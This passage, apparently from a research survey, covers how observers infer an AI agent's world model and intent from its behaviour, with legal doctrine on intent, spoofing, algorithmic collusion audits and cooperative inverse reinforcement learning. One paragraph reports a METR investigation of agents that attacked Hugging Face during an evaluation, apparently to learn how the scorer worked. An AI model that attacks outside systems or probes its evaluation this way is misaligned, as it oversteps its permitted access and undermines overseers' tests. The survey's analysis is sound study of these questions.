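Letcher and colleagues prove that this generalises. When actions have predictable results and there are finitely many states, one goal is enough to recover the agent's world model, unless two states are equally good for reaching that goal, as two rooms equally far from the exit would be. When results are uncertain, as many goals as there are states are enough, provided the goals are sufficiently different. With too few goals, part of the recovered model comes from the observer's initial guess.

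In practice, fewer goals were often enough. In a simulated building with four rooms, one goal was enough to extract an almost perfect world model when moves always worked, four when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. In a simulation of a robot arm, four goals about only the arm's position were enough to recover how its speed would change too. A new policy trained only in the extracted model could then reach target speeds almost optimally. In the mountain car problem, the researchers trained one agent on positions and another on speeds, and extracted nearly identical world models from both. Agents with different objectives can evidently share a world model, so finding the model doesn't reveal the objective.

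P-learning needs the Q-values themselves, whereas softmax behaviour reveals only the differences between them in each state.

### Known goals and known world models

Both methods require knowledge of the agent's goals, while IRL requires knowledge of its world model. An observer who knows neither again cannot tell how much of the walker's behaviour comes from her dislike and how much from her doubt.

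An observer can avoid this circularity if the agent follows instructions. The observer tells the agent to pursue many different goals, recovers its world model, and then uses that model to infer what the agent wants when nobody has told it what to do. This assumes that the agent relies on the same world model in both situations. Reddy and colleagues' method makes the same assumption.

The observer can partly check whether the agent is following instructions. An agent that achieves a goal half the time can't be falling short of the best possible by more than half, so its success rate puts an upper limit on $\delta$ even if the observer knows nothing about the dynamics. But this check works only for the version of the theorem about the real world. If the walker keeps losing her ten-day bets, she may be wrong about the bridge or not care about the prize. To recover beliefs that may be false,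 the observer has to assume she is trying to win.

Varied environments help from the other side by narrowing down the reward, but only if the agent understands each new one.

### From new goals to new environments

Knowing the transition function is enough to pursue any goal in the same environment, but may not be enough when the environment changes. In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that adapts well to a sufficiently wide range of changes must have learned a *causal* world model, a model of what causes what. Richens and colleagues point out that this is more than an agent needs to pursue new goals in the same environment. If two things change in the same step, it may be impossible to tell from the transition probabilities which one causes the other.

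For example, the walker may have noticed that a flag flies on days when the bridge is open. She can use the flag without knowing whether the bridge-keeper raises it because the bridge is open or whether raising it opens the bridge. The difference matters when a stranger raises the flag. An observer who has only seen her use it on ordinary days can't tell what she will do then.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can still predict in cases like this. They represent the agent's beliefs as a *structural causal model*, which specifies how each variable depends on the others and on unobserved factors, and also implies what would happen if someone intervened to set a variable. They assume that the agent maximises a utility the observer knows, that the observer has unlimited data on what happens after each decision,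 and that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that it predicts the results of its decisions exactly right in the environment where the observer has watched it.

### Two world models and one set of data

The main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Each patient's blood pressure is in one of two ranges, A or B. Patients come in five equally common types, but neither the AI nor the observer can tell which type a patient is. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works and in which blood-pressure range.

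Doctors now want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure in range A. The table gives two models of what would happen. Each entry lists the result of treatment 0, then the result of treatment 1.

| Patients | Usual range | Usual result | All in range A, first model | All in range A, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | A | fails / works | fails / works | fails / works |
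| Type 2 | B | fails / works | fails / fails | works / fails |
| Type 3 | B | works / fails | fails / works | works / fails |
| Type 4 | A | works / works | works / works | works / works |
| Type 5 | B | fails / fails | fails / works | works / fails |
| Success rate | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Both models fit all the existing data, because types 2, 3 and 5 have never had blood pressure in range A. An AI with the first model will choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and an AI with the second will choose treatment 0. The observer knows what the AI wants and that all its predictions about its usual patients are correct, but still can't tell which treatment it will choose for the new ones.

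### The range of possible preferences

Bellot and colleagues define the AI's *preference gap* between two decisions as the difference between the success rates it expects from them. With no data, the gap between treatments 1 and 0 could be anything from −1 to 1.

The data determine the outcomes for types 1 and 4, who were already in range A. Treatment 1 works for both, which contributes 0.4 to its success rate, and treatment 0 works for one, which contributes 0.2. The other three types make up 60% of patients, and the AI could believe anything about them. In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails for all three and treatment 0 works for all three, so the gap is $0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$. In the best case, the reverse happens and the gap is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$.

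The advantage of treatment 1 is therefore at least −0.4, and the advantage of treatment 0 is at least −0.8. Since either treatment could be better, the observer can't rule out either. Bellot and colleagues prove that these limits are exact, so no analysis of the same data could narrow them.

Whether the observer can predict the AI's choice depends largely on how unusual the new situation is. If treatment 1 always works in range A and treatment 0 works there half the time, as here, the observer can predict that the AI will choose treatment 1 once more than two-thirds of the usual patients are in range A. With more than two treatments, the observer may be able to rule out a dangerous one without knowing which of the others the AI will choose, which may be enough for a safety check.

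An AI whose beliefs are slightly wrong is harder to predict. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the AI's probabilities to be off by up to 0.1, their limits fell from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. They estimated the new limits by random sampling; the exact values are −0.6 and −0.9. They also considered an AI that has learned to pursue its own notion of recovery instead of the measured one. If it regards at least 90% of measured recoveries as real, the limits are −0.64 and −0.82. If nothing connects the two notions, the observer can't predict anything.

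These are worst cases over every world model that fits the data, however strange. The second model in the table requires treatment 0 to work for every patient whose blood pressure the second drug changes, and treatment 1 to fail for all of them. A doctor might have good reasons to think that unlikely, and to doubt that the AI believes it. But those reasons come from medical knowledge, and we can't tell from the AI's behaviour whether the AI shares them.

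### Vague changes and additional environments

Sometimes the AI learns that something has changed but not how. For example, the hospital may tell it that the causes of high blood pressure are different in a new population. Bellot and colleagues prove that the preference gap can then be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the AI has done before. The observer can't predict how the AI will interpret such a vague warning.

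More detail about the new patients can tighten these limits. Suppose the AI and the observer both learn that 90% of the new patients are in range A, compared with 40% of the old ones. For a patient in range A, the advantage of treatment 1 is then at least −0.55. The corresponding limit for treatment 0 is still −1, so neither treatment can be ruled out. Unlike the earlier limits, these may not be the best possible.

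Watching the AI in additional environments can narrow the range but never widen it, provided the AI is grounded in those environments too. Suppose the new situation will set patients' blood pressure and diet to particular values. If only 20% of ordinary patients already have both values, the AI could believe anything about the other 80%. If we have also watched the AI work in a clinic that gives everyone that diet, and 70% of patients there have that blood pressure, the uncertain share falls to 30%.

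Causal knowledge can also help. If nothing unobserved affected both blood pressure and recovery, patients already in range A would be representative of everyone else. Treatment 1 would then work for all the new patients and treatment 0 for half, so an AI that knew this would choose treatment 1.

The analysis doesn't cover systems with feedback, in which the outcome of one decision affects the causes of the next. It also doesn't use anything the AI might say about its plans. Bellot and colleagues note that a language model asked which treatment it would choose for the new patients might not do what it says.

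### What an AI believes about fairness and harm

An observer may also want to know whether an AI believes its decisions are fair. One definition, *counterfactual fairness*, compares a person's actual outcome with the outcome they would have had if they had belonged to a different group, such as another race or gender. The fairness gap is the difference the AI expects between the two outcomes.

Suppose a treatment works for 70% of the patients in one group. The AI might believe that the treatment would have worked for all of these patients if they had belonged to the other group, a gap of 0.3, or for none of them, a gap of −0.7. Bellot and colleagues prove that every value in between is also possible, whatever the AI does. This range always includes zero and is always 1 wide, so behaviour can never prove that the AI believes it is being unfair, or even that it believes it is being nearly fair.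 The data never contain the same patient in both groups, and an AI that simply maximises recoveries has no reason to let its beliefs about this comparison change its choices.

A different definition, *direct discrimination*, is how much the outcome would change if someone altered only the person's group and held everything else fixed. The AI's behaviour does narrow the range of values it could believe this change to have, but often only slightly. If the cases being compared make up 10% of the data, the width of the range falls only from 2 to 1.9.

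Perceived harm is easier to pin down. On the definition that Bellot and colleagues use, a decision harms someone if they would have been better off under a default decision. When outcomes are simply good or bad, the expected harm is the probability that the default would have worked and the chosen decision doesn't. Suppose the default treatment works for 70% of patients and the AI chooses one that works for 90%. The new treatment fails only 10% of patients, so it can harm at most 10%. It may harm none, if everyone the old treatment would have helped is among the 90%. In general, if the default works with probability $E_0$ and the chosen decision with probability $E_1$, the expected harm is between

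$$\max(0,\; E_0 - E_1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min(E_0,\; 1 - E_1).$$

The formula printed in the paper is different and seems to be a mistake. It would put the harm in this example between 60% and 70%, which is the range for the probability that *both* treatments work. The conclusion that observers can put bounds on perceived harm still holds, although the paper's introduction groups harm with fairness as something behaviour can't reveal.

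This matters for deciding whether to blame a system or its owner for foreseeable damage, but the limits concern what the AI expects, not what it aims for. An AI that expects to harm 10% of patients may accept this harm as a side effect of helping the others.

### Looking inside a language model

Since the same behaviour can fit several world models, an observer might look for evidence inside the agent. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model whose internals OpenAI has made public. They gave the model a text map of an entire grid, including any walls, and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The model made ten attempts at each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like.

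The agent's moves became less accurate and less consistent as the grids grew larger and had more walls. It was probably worse at finding the way in difficult mazes, but an observer who measured only how closely it followed the best route might conclude that it cared less about the goal. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, which suggests that the agent was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the map.

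The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every attempt. It still picked up the key 17% of the time when they removed the door and left the key, and 75% of its few wasted moves went towards the key. In another test, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in 67% of attempts. It reached the goal 71% of the time with the key there and 76% without it, but with only about 100 pairs of attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance.

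A simple IRL method would explain the detours by giving the key a small reward of its own. The instructions explained what keys and doors were for, so the model may instead have acted as if it might need the key later, and its moves are the same in both cases.

Arghal and colleagues studied what the model represented internally using *probes*, small networks trained to read a particular fact from the model's activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. After the model reasoned in writing about its next move, its activity contained less about the layout and its longer plans, and more about the immediate move.

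With the map, an observer can better judge the model's mistakes. If the model turns left when the goal is on the right, but its internal map shows the goal on the left, the mistake is evidence of a false belief rather than a different objective.

However, a probe can find information that the model never uses. Richens and colleagues add that it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent or in the probe, because researchers train probes on the answers they are looking for. A stronger test is to change the internal map and see whether the agent changes course to match. The grid study also covers a single model in a simple, fully visible world. The researchers found that language models, including the most advanced ones, did badly when they could see only part of a grid, which made it hard to tell whether the models were unable to reach the goal or were not pursuing it. The researchers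 also told the model its goal, so they could test how well it pursued that goal, but not whether an observer could have discovered a goal that nobody had given it.

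## Inferred intent in law and regulation

Courts often have to decide what someone was trying to do, and they usually infer it from what the person did, what they said and the circumstances. In criminal law, intent affects how serious an offence is. Killing someone on purpose is murder, while killing them by taking an unreasonable risk is usually manslaughter. For some offences, intent determines whether the act was illegal at all. Traders routinely cancel orders, but in the United States it is illegal to place an order on a futures exchange while already intending to cancel it.

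### Four levels of fault

Suppose again that the walker ruins fresh concrete on the bridge, but this time she can get across. Her legal position depends on her state of mind.

| Level of fault | What she wanted | What she believed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | To spoil the concrete | Walking on it could spoil it |
| Oblique intent | To get across | Walking on it was virtually certain to spoil it |
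| Recklessness | To get across | There was a real risk of spoiling it, which she took without good reason |
| Negligence | To get across | Nothing about the concrete, though a reasonable person would have seen the risk |

Her objective is the same in the last three rows. An observer who recovered her reward function perfectly couldn't tell oblique intent from recklessness or negligence, because these differ in what she believed or should have believed.

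In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) traces these levels through English and American law. Direct intent requires only that the person thought the result possible. An assassin who hits his target from so far away that he expected to miss still intended to kill. Oblique intent, which covers side effects, requires near certainty. Under the English case of Woollin, jurors may infer intent to kill only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and the defendant realised it. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have adapted, calls the two levels "purpose" and "knowledge".

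In DPP v Smith, reported in 1961, an English court held that people intend the natural consequences of their actions, as a reasonable person would foresee them. This amounts to assuming that the agent knows the true dynamics, which is close to the usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning. The rule didn't last, because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter.

Courts now judge a defendant's intent by his own world model, even when it is wrong. Someone who plants fake explosives that undercover police sold him as real can be guilty of attempted murder. The rule can also help a defendant. In Taaffe, a man carrying cannabis into Britain thought he was carrying currency, and thought that this was illegal. The court judged him on the facts as he believed them and found him not guilty, because importing currency was lawful.

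### Ashton's definitions for algorithms

Ashton wanted definitions that a court or a developer could apply to a machine. An agent directly intends a result $X$ by taking action $a$ if it meets four conditions:

1. **Free agency.** The agent could have done something else.
2. **Knowledge.** It can observe or infer whether $X$ happens.
3. **Foreseeable causality.** According to the agent's own current estimate, $a$ can cause $X$.
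4. **Aim.** Either the agent aims at $X$, or some other action was available that it expected to be less likely to cause $X$.

The third condition makes the agent's world model part of the definition. Under a further rule, an agent that directly intends a result also directly intends every intermediate result it must cause to bring it about.

To obliquely intend a result $X$, an agent must intend some other result $Y$ and believe that $X is almost certain, given either the action alone or the action together with $Y$. Suppose a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the plane's insurance, and thinks the bomb has a 10% chance of exploding. The passengers' deaths are not almost certain given only that he plants the bomb, since $P(X \mid a) = 0.1$, but they are almost certain if his plan works, since $P(X \mid a, Y) \approx 1$, so he obliquely intends them. He has the same intent even if the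 bomb turns out to be a dud.

The second half of the fourth condition is too broad. A driver who takes her car to work can foresee that she might injure a pedestrian, and knows that walking would be less likely to do so. She therefore meets all four conditions and counts as directly intending the injury. The same reasoning makes the passengers' deaths directly intended, so few cases would count only as oblique intent. Ashton defends the clause as a reflection of how courts infer aims from choices, but concedes that a car following it strictly might never drive at all. The definitions work better if a court relies on the explicit aim and treats the available alternatives as evidence of it.

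Repeated decisions also make it harder to judge whether an algorithm's owner knew that harm was virtually certain. If the algorithm has a 0.5% chance of causing harm each time it acts, harm from any single decision is far from certain, but the chance of at least one harm over 1,000 independent decisions is 99.3%. The answer depends on whether a court considers each decision separately or the deployment as a whole.

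### Whose model of the world

Ashton's third condition refers to the agent's estimate of what its action will cause, but a model-free agent makes no such estimate. It looks up an action that worked in training. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that it can still have intentions, since people also act intentionally out of habit, without planning each movement. A model-free agent's reward function gives it an aim, and it takes an action because that action led to reward before. They admit that calling this a belief may be a stretch, and suggest an alternative test from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, under which an agent intends an effect if its action would be a failure without it. An agent that keeps estimates of value could register such a failure as a kind of disappointment.

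Identifying what the agent intended still requires a model, to work out which results were ends, means or side effects. Ashton and Franklin propose using whatever formed the agent's strategy. For a model-free agent, this is the training data or the environment that generated them.

This works for the rat whose levers the experimenter swapped overnight, assuming it learned by trial and error. If we interpret its behaviour using the wiring it learned on, we correctly infer that it is trying to reach the right-hand chamber.

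Treating the training environment as the agent's world model works less well when the environment contains more than the agent could learn. Suppose a delivery robot trains in a simulator where squeezing past a parked bicycle nearly always knocks it over, but the bicycle falls behind the robot, where its sensors can't detect it, and the fall doesn't affect its reward. A court that used the simulator as the robot's world model would find that the robot knew the bicycle would fall, even though nothing in the robot's observations or rewards showed this. Ashton's knowledge condition would rule out intent here, but only if the court checks what the robot could observe.

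The robot's training data can also differ from the simulated environment on things the robot does observe. If the simulated ferry runs on 90% of days but was cancelled both times the robot tried it in training, the robot may avoid ferries permanently. Its experience is therefore a better guide to its intent than the simulator is. The simulator is more useful for showing what the robot could have learned, which is relevant to whether its developer was negligent.

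Even the right record may be hard to use, because a neural network can generalise in ways its data don't determine, and a court can't rerun a large language model's whole training. For agents that have Q-values, Letcher and colleagues' method of extracting a world model from those values might provide a more direct answer, if the examiner knows the agent's goals.

A subjective test also gives developers a reason to keep their systems ignorant. For example, a car trained in a simulator without pedestrians could never intend to hit one. Ashton anticipates that algorithms might avoid findings of intent by misjudging probabilities. Courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, and could apply this doctrine of wilful blindness to the developer.

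### Fixing the outcome and watching for a change

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define an agent as intending an outcome if it would have no reason to act were that outcome guaranteed anyway. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He values the money at 10 and the effort and worry of starting the fire at −3, so burning the garage is worth 7 to him and leaving it alone is worth 0. If he were guaranteed the money anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10 and he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, burning the garage would still be worth 7 and leaving it alone 0, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

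In general, an agent that follows policy $\pi$ intends the outcomes $Y$ if, for some alternative policy $\hat\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_\pi}\big],$$

where $U$ is the agent's utility and the subscript means that $Y$ turns out as it would have under $\pi$. No smaller set of outcomes may satisfy the condition, which keeps side effects out. The full definition also fixes the outcomes only in the circumstances where the agent's choice made the difference.

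This definition captures only direct intent. The man with the bomb would still want to plant it if the passengers were going to die anyway, so under it he did not intend their deaths. That reasonably describes his reasons, but a prosecutor would need Ashton's broader definition.

The expectations in the formula come from the agent's own model. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which an observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every possible change in its environment and changes its policy only when it gains by it.

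Researchers applied the behavioural test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the coin was placed right in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, which suggests that it intended to get the coin.

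The test was applied to GPT-4 by changing the prompt. When asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, the model told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Under this test, the change in its answer implies that the model had intended to get the user medical help.

Another result is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But the new wording, which was meant to fix only that outcome, may also have changed the model's beliefs or priorities. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the new wording made it give more weight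 to avoiding harm. These were demonstrations on single prompts, and an investigator would need to test many rewordings to tell these explanations apart.

### Comparing a policy with the best and worst

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, start from a harmful event and measure how close the agent came to making it as likely as possible. Let $P_\pi$ be the probability of the event under the agent's policy, and let $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy could produce. The *intention-quotient* is

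$$\rho = \frac{P_\pi - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}.$$

The denominator is the agent's *scope of agency*. If it is small, the agent could hardly have affected the event, so $\rho$ is weak evidence of the agent's intent.

In their simulated case, a car hits a pedestrian on a crossing when the road is slippery and a parked truck blocks the view. The researchers excluded policies that stop the car when nobody is within 15 metres, and required a quotient of at least 0.75 and a scope of at least 0.5 for sufficient evidence. Averaged over the moments before the collision, the quotient was 0.73 and the scope only 0.18, so they generated similar scenarios with different road conditions, visibility and pedestrian behaviour. With 21 scenarios, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope reached the threshold, so the method found evidence of intent. Of two other cars in the same situation, one scored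 0.14, which is evidence against intent, and the other stayed near 0.53 even after 100 scenarios.

The extra scenarios give some evidence of what the car believes. A car that didn't know about the ice would brake in time on a dry road, which would lower its quotient. But the method cannot distinguish a car that wants to hit someone from one that is only in a hurry. Suppose the probability of a collision can range from 10% to 70%, and a car that cares only about arriving early has a probability of 60%. Its quotient is 0.83, with a scope of 0.6, so it passes both thresholds. Ward and colleagues' test would distinguish the two cars, because the hurried one would drive just as fast if the collision were certain anyway. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the agent believes and claim only incomplete evidence of intent. Their method also needs a correct model of the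 environment.

### Inferring a motive after an incident

Investigators of a real incident may have to work without such a model. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The investigation covered the agents' reasoning and collaboration as well as their behaviour. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked primarily to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

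The phrase "seemed primarily" is suitably cautious, because an agent that wants to understand the scorer and one that wants the answers could attack the same target. The attack alone is therefore weak evidence for either motive. The agents' written reasons help, though they may not match what drives their choices. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, a further check would be to explain the scorer to the agents in a sealed copy of the evaluation and see whether they still attack.

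### When nobody can explain the decision

In a 2018 article on the AI black box, the lawyer Yavar Bathaee argued that legal tests of intent fail for opaque systems, because nobody can prove that a system acted for a forbidden reason without knowing why it acted. Ashton describes two kinds of rule that this affects: offences that consist in acting for a certain reason, and rules that let a claim go ahead only if intent is shown. For example, under Washington v. Davis (1976), showing that an American law affects racial groups unequally is not enough to make it unconstitutional, and a challenger must also show a discriminatory purpose. Watching an opaque system's decisions would not establish such a purpose, since behaviour can't reveal whether an agent believes it is being unfair.

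The objection is weaker for systems that an examiner can run again. In the English case of Moloney, a judge told jurors that they could not take the top off a man's head and look inside. But an examiner can run the same program on many altered versions of an event, which nobody can do with a human defendant.

It remains strong when the law needs a person's intent and the system owner's only instruction was to make money. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange lost its market data, and B2C2's trading program sold at about 250 times the going rate. The programmer had set that price nine months earlier as a safeguard for an empty market. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that they were a mistake B2C2 had exploited. Because the program was deterministic, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer had known when he wrote it. Quoine lost that argument because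 there was no proof that he expected anyone to accept such a price only by mistake. The court's approach gives little guidance for a system that learned its own strategy. Bathaee proposed relaxing the requirements of intent and causation when a system runs unsupervised or nobody can explain it, and keeping them when people supervise a transparent system.

### Spoofing

Since 2010, American law has banned *spoofing* on futures markets, which it defines as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. Suppose a trader wants to buy 10 contracts cheaply. She offers 200 for sale just above the market price. Other traders take this as a sign that the price will drop and lower their own prices by one tick, the smallest price change allowed. She buys her 10 contracts at the lower price, saving one tick on each, and cancels the large order.

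If someone accepts the large order first, she loses, say, one tick on each of the 200 contracts. If the probability of this is $f$, her plan is worth $10 - 200f$ ticks on average, so she expects a profit only if she believes $f$ is below 5%. Someone who really wants to sell hopes that $f$ is high. Cancelling the order whenever buyers come close therefore looks like evidence of spoofing.

An honest dealer may do the same, however. A rush of buyers can mean good news, and a dealer who expects the price to rise will withdraw her offer to avoid selling too cheaply. To tell her from the spoofer, the observer has to know what she expected the price to do, or find other evidence. In 2015, Michael Coscia became the first person criminally convicted under the ban. Prosecutors showed that on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders led to trades but only 0.08% of his large ones.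 The programmer who built his software also testified that it was designed to keep the large orders from being filled. The appeal court distinguished such orders from those that a trader will cancel only if some later event occurs.

A trading program might discover the strategy by itself, with profit as its only reward. Under Ashton's means-end rule, it would intend the cancellations, because the plan makes money only if the large orders don't go through. Ashton and Franklin's answer suggests that an examiner could check this by retraining the program in a simulated market where other traders ignore large orders. If the program stops placing them, it was probably placing them for their effect on other traders.

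Researchers have used IRL to tell traders apart. In 2012, Steve Yang and colleagues modelled trading as an MDP and inferred reward functions from orders in a simulated market for S&P 500 futures. They used the rewards to distinguish high-frequency trading from other strategies with more than 90% accuracy. In 2015, Yang and colleagues applied the approach to real futures data and reported that they could use the inferred rewards to classify traders accurately and group them meaningfully.

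These studies could help a regulator decide whom to investigate, but they don't establish intent to cancel. Classification works even if every inferred reward is wrong, provided that traders of the same type have similar inferred rewards. An honest dealer and a spoofer with different beliefs about prices might also have similar inferred rewards.

### Rules about effects

Legislators can avoid some of these problems by prohibiting what a system does, regardless of intent. Ashton and Franklin point out that the draft of the EU's AI Act banned subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort a person's behaviour harmfully. The final text of Article 5 covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of doing so, which means a regulator who can show the effect no longer has to prove that anyone intended it.

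Purpose still matters under the Act. Besides subliminal techniques, the same provision covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones, and regulators who set fines must consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent. The effect can also be difficult to prove. The system must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A regulator can't establish this just by counting how many people bought something, because it depends on their beliefs and choices.

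### Auditing prices for collusion

In price-fixing cases, American courts generally require evidence that sellers made an agreement. It is generally legal for each seller to keep its prices high simply because it expects the others to do the same. In simulations, pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that examines whether each seller's prices were good responses to the market it faced, regardless of the algorithms' objectives.

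The audit computes *calibrated regret*, the extra profit a seller could have made by consistently replacing some of its prices with others, for example by charging 0.52 every time it charged 0.60. Let $p_t$ be the price in round $t$, $x_t(p)$ the amount the seller would have sold at price $p$, $c$ its cost per item, and $\sigma$ a rule for replacing prices. Leaving aside the averaging over the algorithm's own random choices, the audit estimates

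$$\min_{c}\; \max_{\sigma}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(\sigma(p_t)-c)\,x_t(\sigma(p_t)) - (p_t-c)\,x_t(p_t)\Big].$$

The regulator doesn't know the seller's cost, so it uses the cost within an allowed range that gives the seller the lowest regret. The seller passes if this regret is low after the regulator adds a margin of error. The test is similar to Afriat's test of a shopper's purchases, because both check whether any admissible objective would explain the behaviour.

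The record shows sales only at the prices the seller charged. To estimate sales at other prices, the audit uses the algorithm's randomness. If the algorithm had a 10% chance of posting a price, posted it and made a sale, the audit counts ten sales at that price and none at any other. These estimates are right on average but very noisy.

Hartline and colleagues give an example with two sellers whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer's valuations of the two products are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Competition leads to prices of about 0.50 and 0.55, but the sellers earn more if they charge 0.60 and 0.66. At those prices, the first seller makes about 0.171 per buyer. If she lowered her price to 0.52 while her rival stayed at 0.66, she would make 0.177. Her regret is the difference, 0.006, which shows that she is not responding to her rival's price as well as she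 could.

That is a small amount to detect. With ten price levels, each posted at least 1% of the time, their formula guarantees a margin of error of 0.006 at 95% confidence only after about 470 billion rounds. This is a worst-case bound, and real markets may need far fewer rounds, but the audit suits busy online markets better than a local shop.

A simpler audit, which compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned, would miss some collusion. If the first seller can recognise buyers with low valuations, she can charge them 0.30 and charge everyone else 0.66, matching her rival. No single price would earn her more, but she would earn more by replacing 0.66 with 0.60, so the calibrated audit detects the collusion.

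Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, removed the requirement that an algorithm try every price in every round. Where data are missing, their audit assumes the highest regret consistent with the available data, so the seller must supply evidence that its prices were competitive. A drawback is that honest sellers can fail the audit if they try too few prices or if their algorithms are bad at making money.

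The audit can also pass sellers who collude. If the regulator allows any cost up to 0.26, the first seller's price of 0.60 becomes her best response to a rival's price of 0.66, and her regret falls to zero, although her true cost is 0.1. In simulations, Hartline and colleagues found that learning algorithms given their true costs could settle on prices above the competitive level and still pass when the range of allowed costs was wide. They recommend that regulators investigate a seller's real costs to narrow that range.

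Sellers can also pass the test by ignoring information that would have led them to charge less. A seller who knows that demand is weak on Mondays but charges the same price all week looks just like one who never noticed.

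## Inferred intent in collaboration

People may behave differently when they work with a robot that watches them and acts on what it infers, whereas taxi drivers in Pittsburgh had no reason to think about what an algorithm would learn from their routes. A person working with a robot might do something inefficient because it shows more clearly what she wants, and a robot that expects her to be efficient could then misread her.

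### A reward that only one party knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on parameters $\theta$ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior over $\theta$, updates it as it watches her, and tries to maximise her reward. It doesn't adopt her desires as its own, so if she wants coffee in the morning, the robot should bring her some rather than want coffee itself.

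In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person, and each staple is worth $1-\theta$. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so she slightly prefers staples.

| She makes | Value of her items | The robot then makes | Value of its items | Total |
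|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

Working alone, she would make two staples. With the robot watching, she does better to give up 0.02 and make one of each, because this shows the robot that she values them about equally. In the best joint strategy, she does this whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). She needs no separate reward for teaching, since she benefits from what the robot makes afterwards.

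Ordinary IRL is the robot's best response to a person who ignores it, but such a person usually doesn't give the most useful demonstration. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid with 500 random reward functions. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other squares. An instructive demonstrator also visited other good areas, and the robot then lost less reward when it acted alone. Teaching worked best when the robot expected the human to be moderately noisy. A robot that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many reward functions that share a best path, and one that expects random behaviour learns nothing.

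### What the two parties must know about each other

The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would interpret her, and the theory assumes even more. Both parties know the robot's prior, see the state of the world and each other's actions, and use the same transition function. They also agree on a joint strategy before the human learns $\theta$. These assumptions turn the game into a planning problem for a single agent that can't see $\theta$, which is much easier to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) makes the problem easier still and doesn't require the human to be rational. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both parties to follow a set strategy is clearly infeasible in reality.

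Without an agreed strategy, teaching can backfire. Suppose a teacher leaves the coffee pot on the hotplate too long to show the robot what to do when that happens. A robot that expects an expert demonstration may conclude that she likes burnt coffee. Teaching can also fail because of the robot's prior. If its designers ruled out anyone preferring staples, no demonstration will convince the robot that someone does, and a teacher who doesn't know about the prior won't understand why.

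The shared transition function is the most restrictive assumption for this subject. The robot knows everything about the human except $\theta$, so it cannot represent her false beliefs and has to attribute their effects to her preferences.

### Helping someone who is mistaken

An assistant that allows for a person's false beliefs has to choose whether to help with the action she has started, pursue the outcome she seems to want, or correct her belief.

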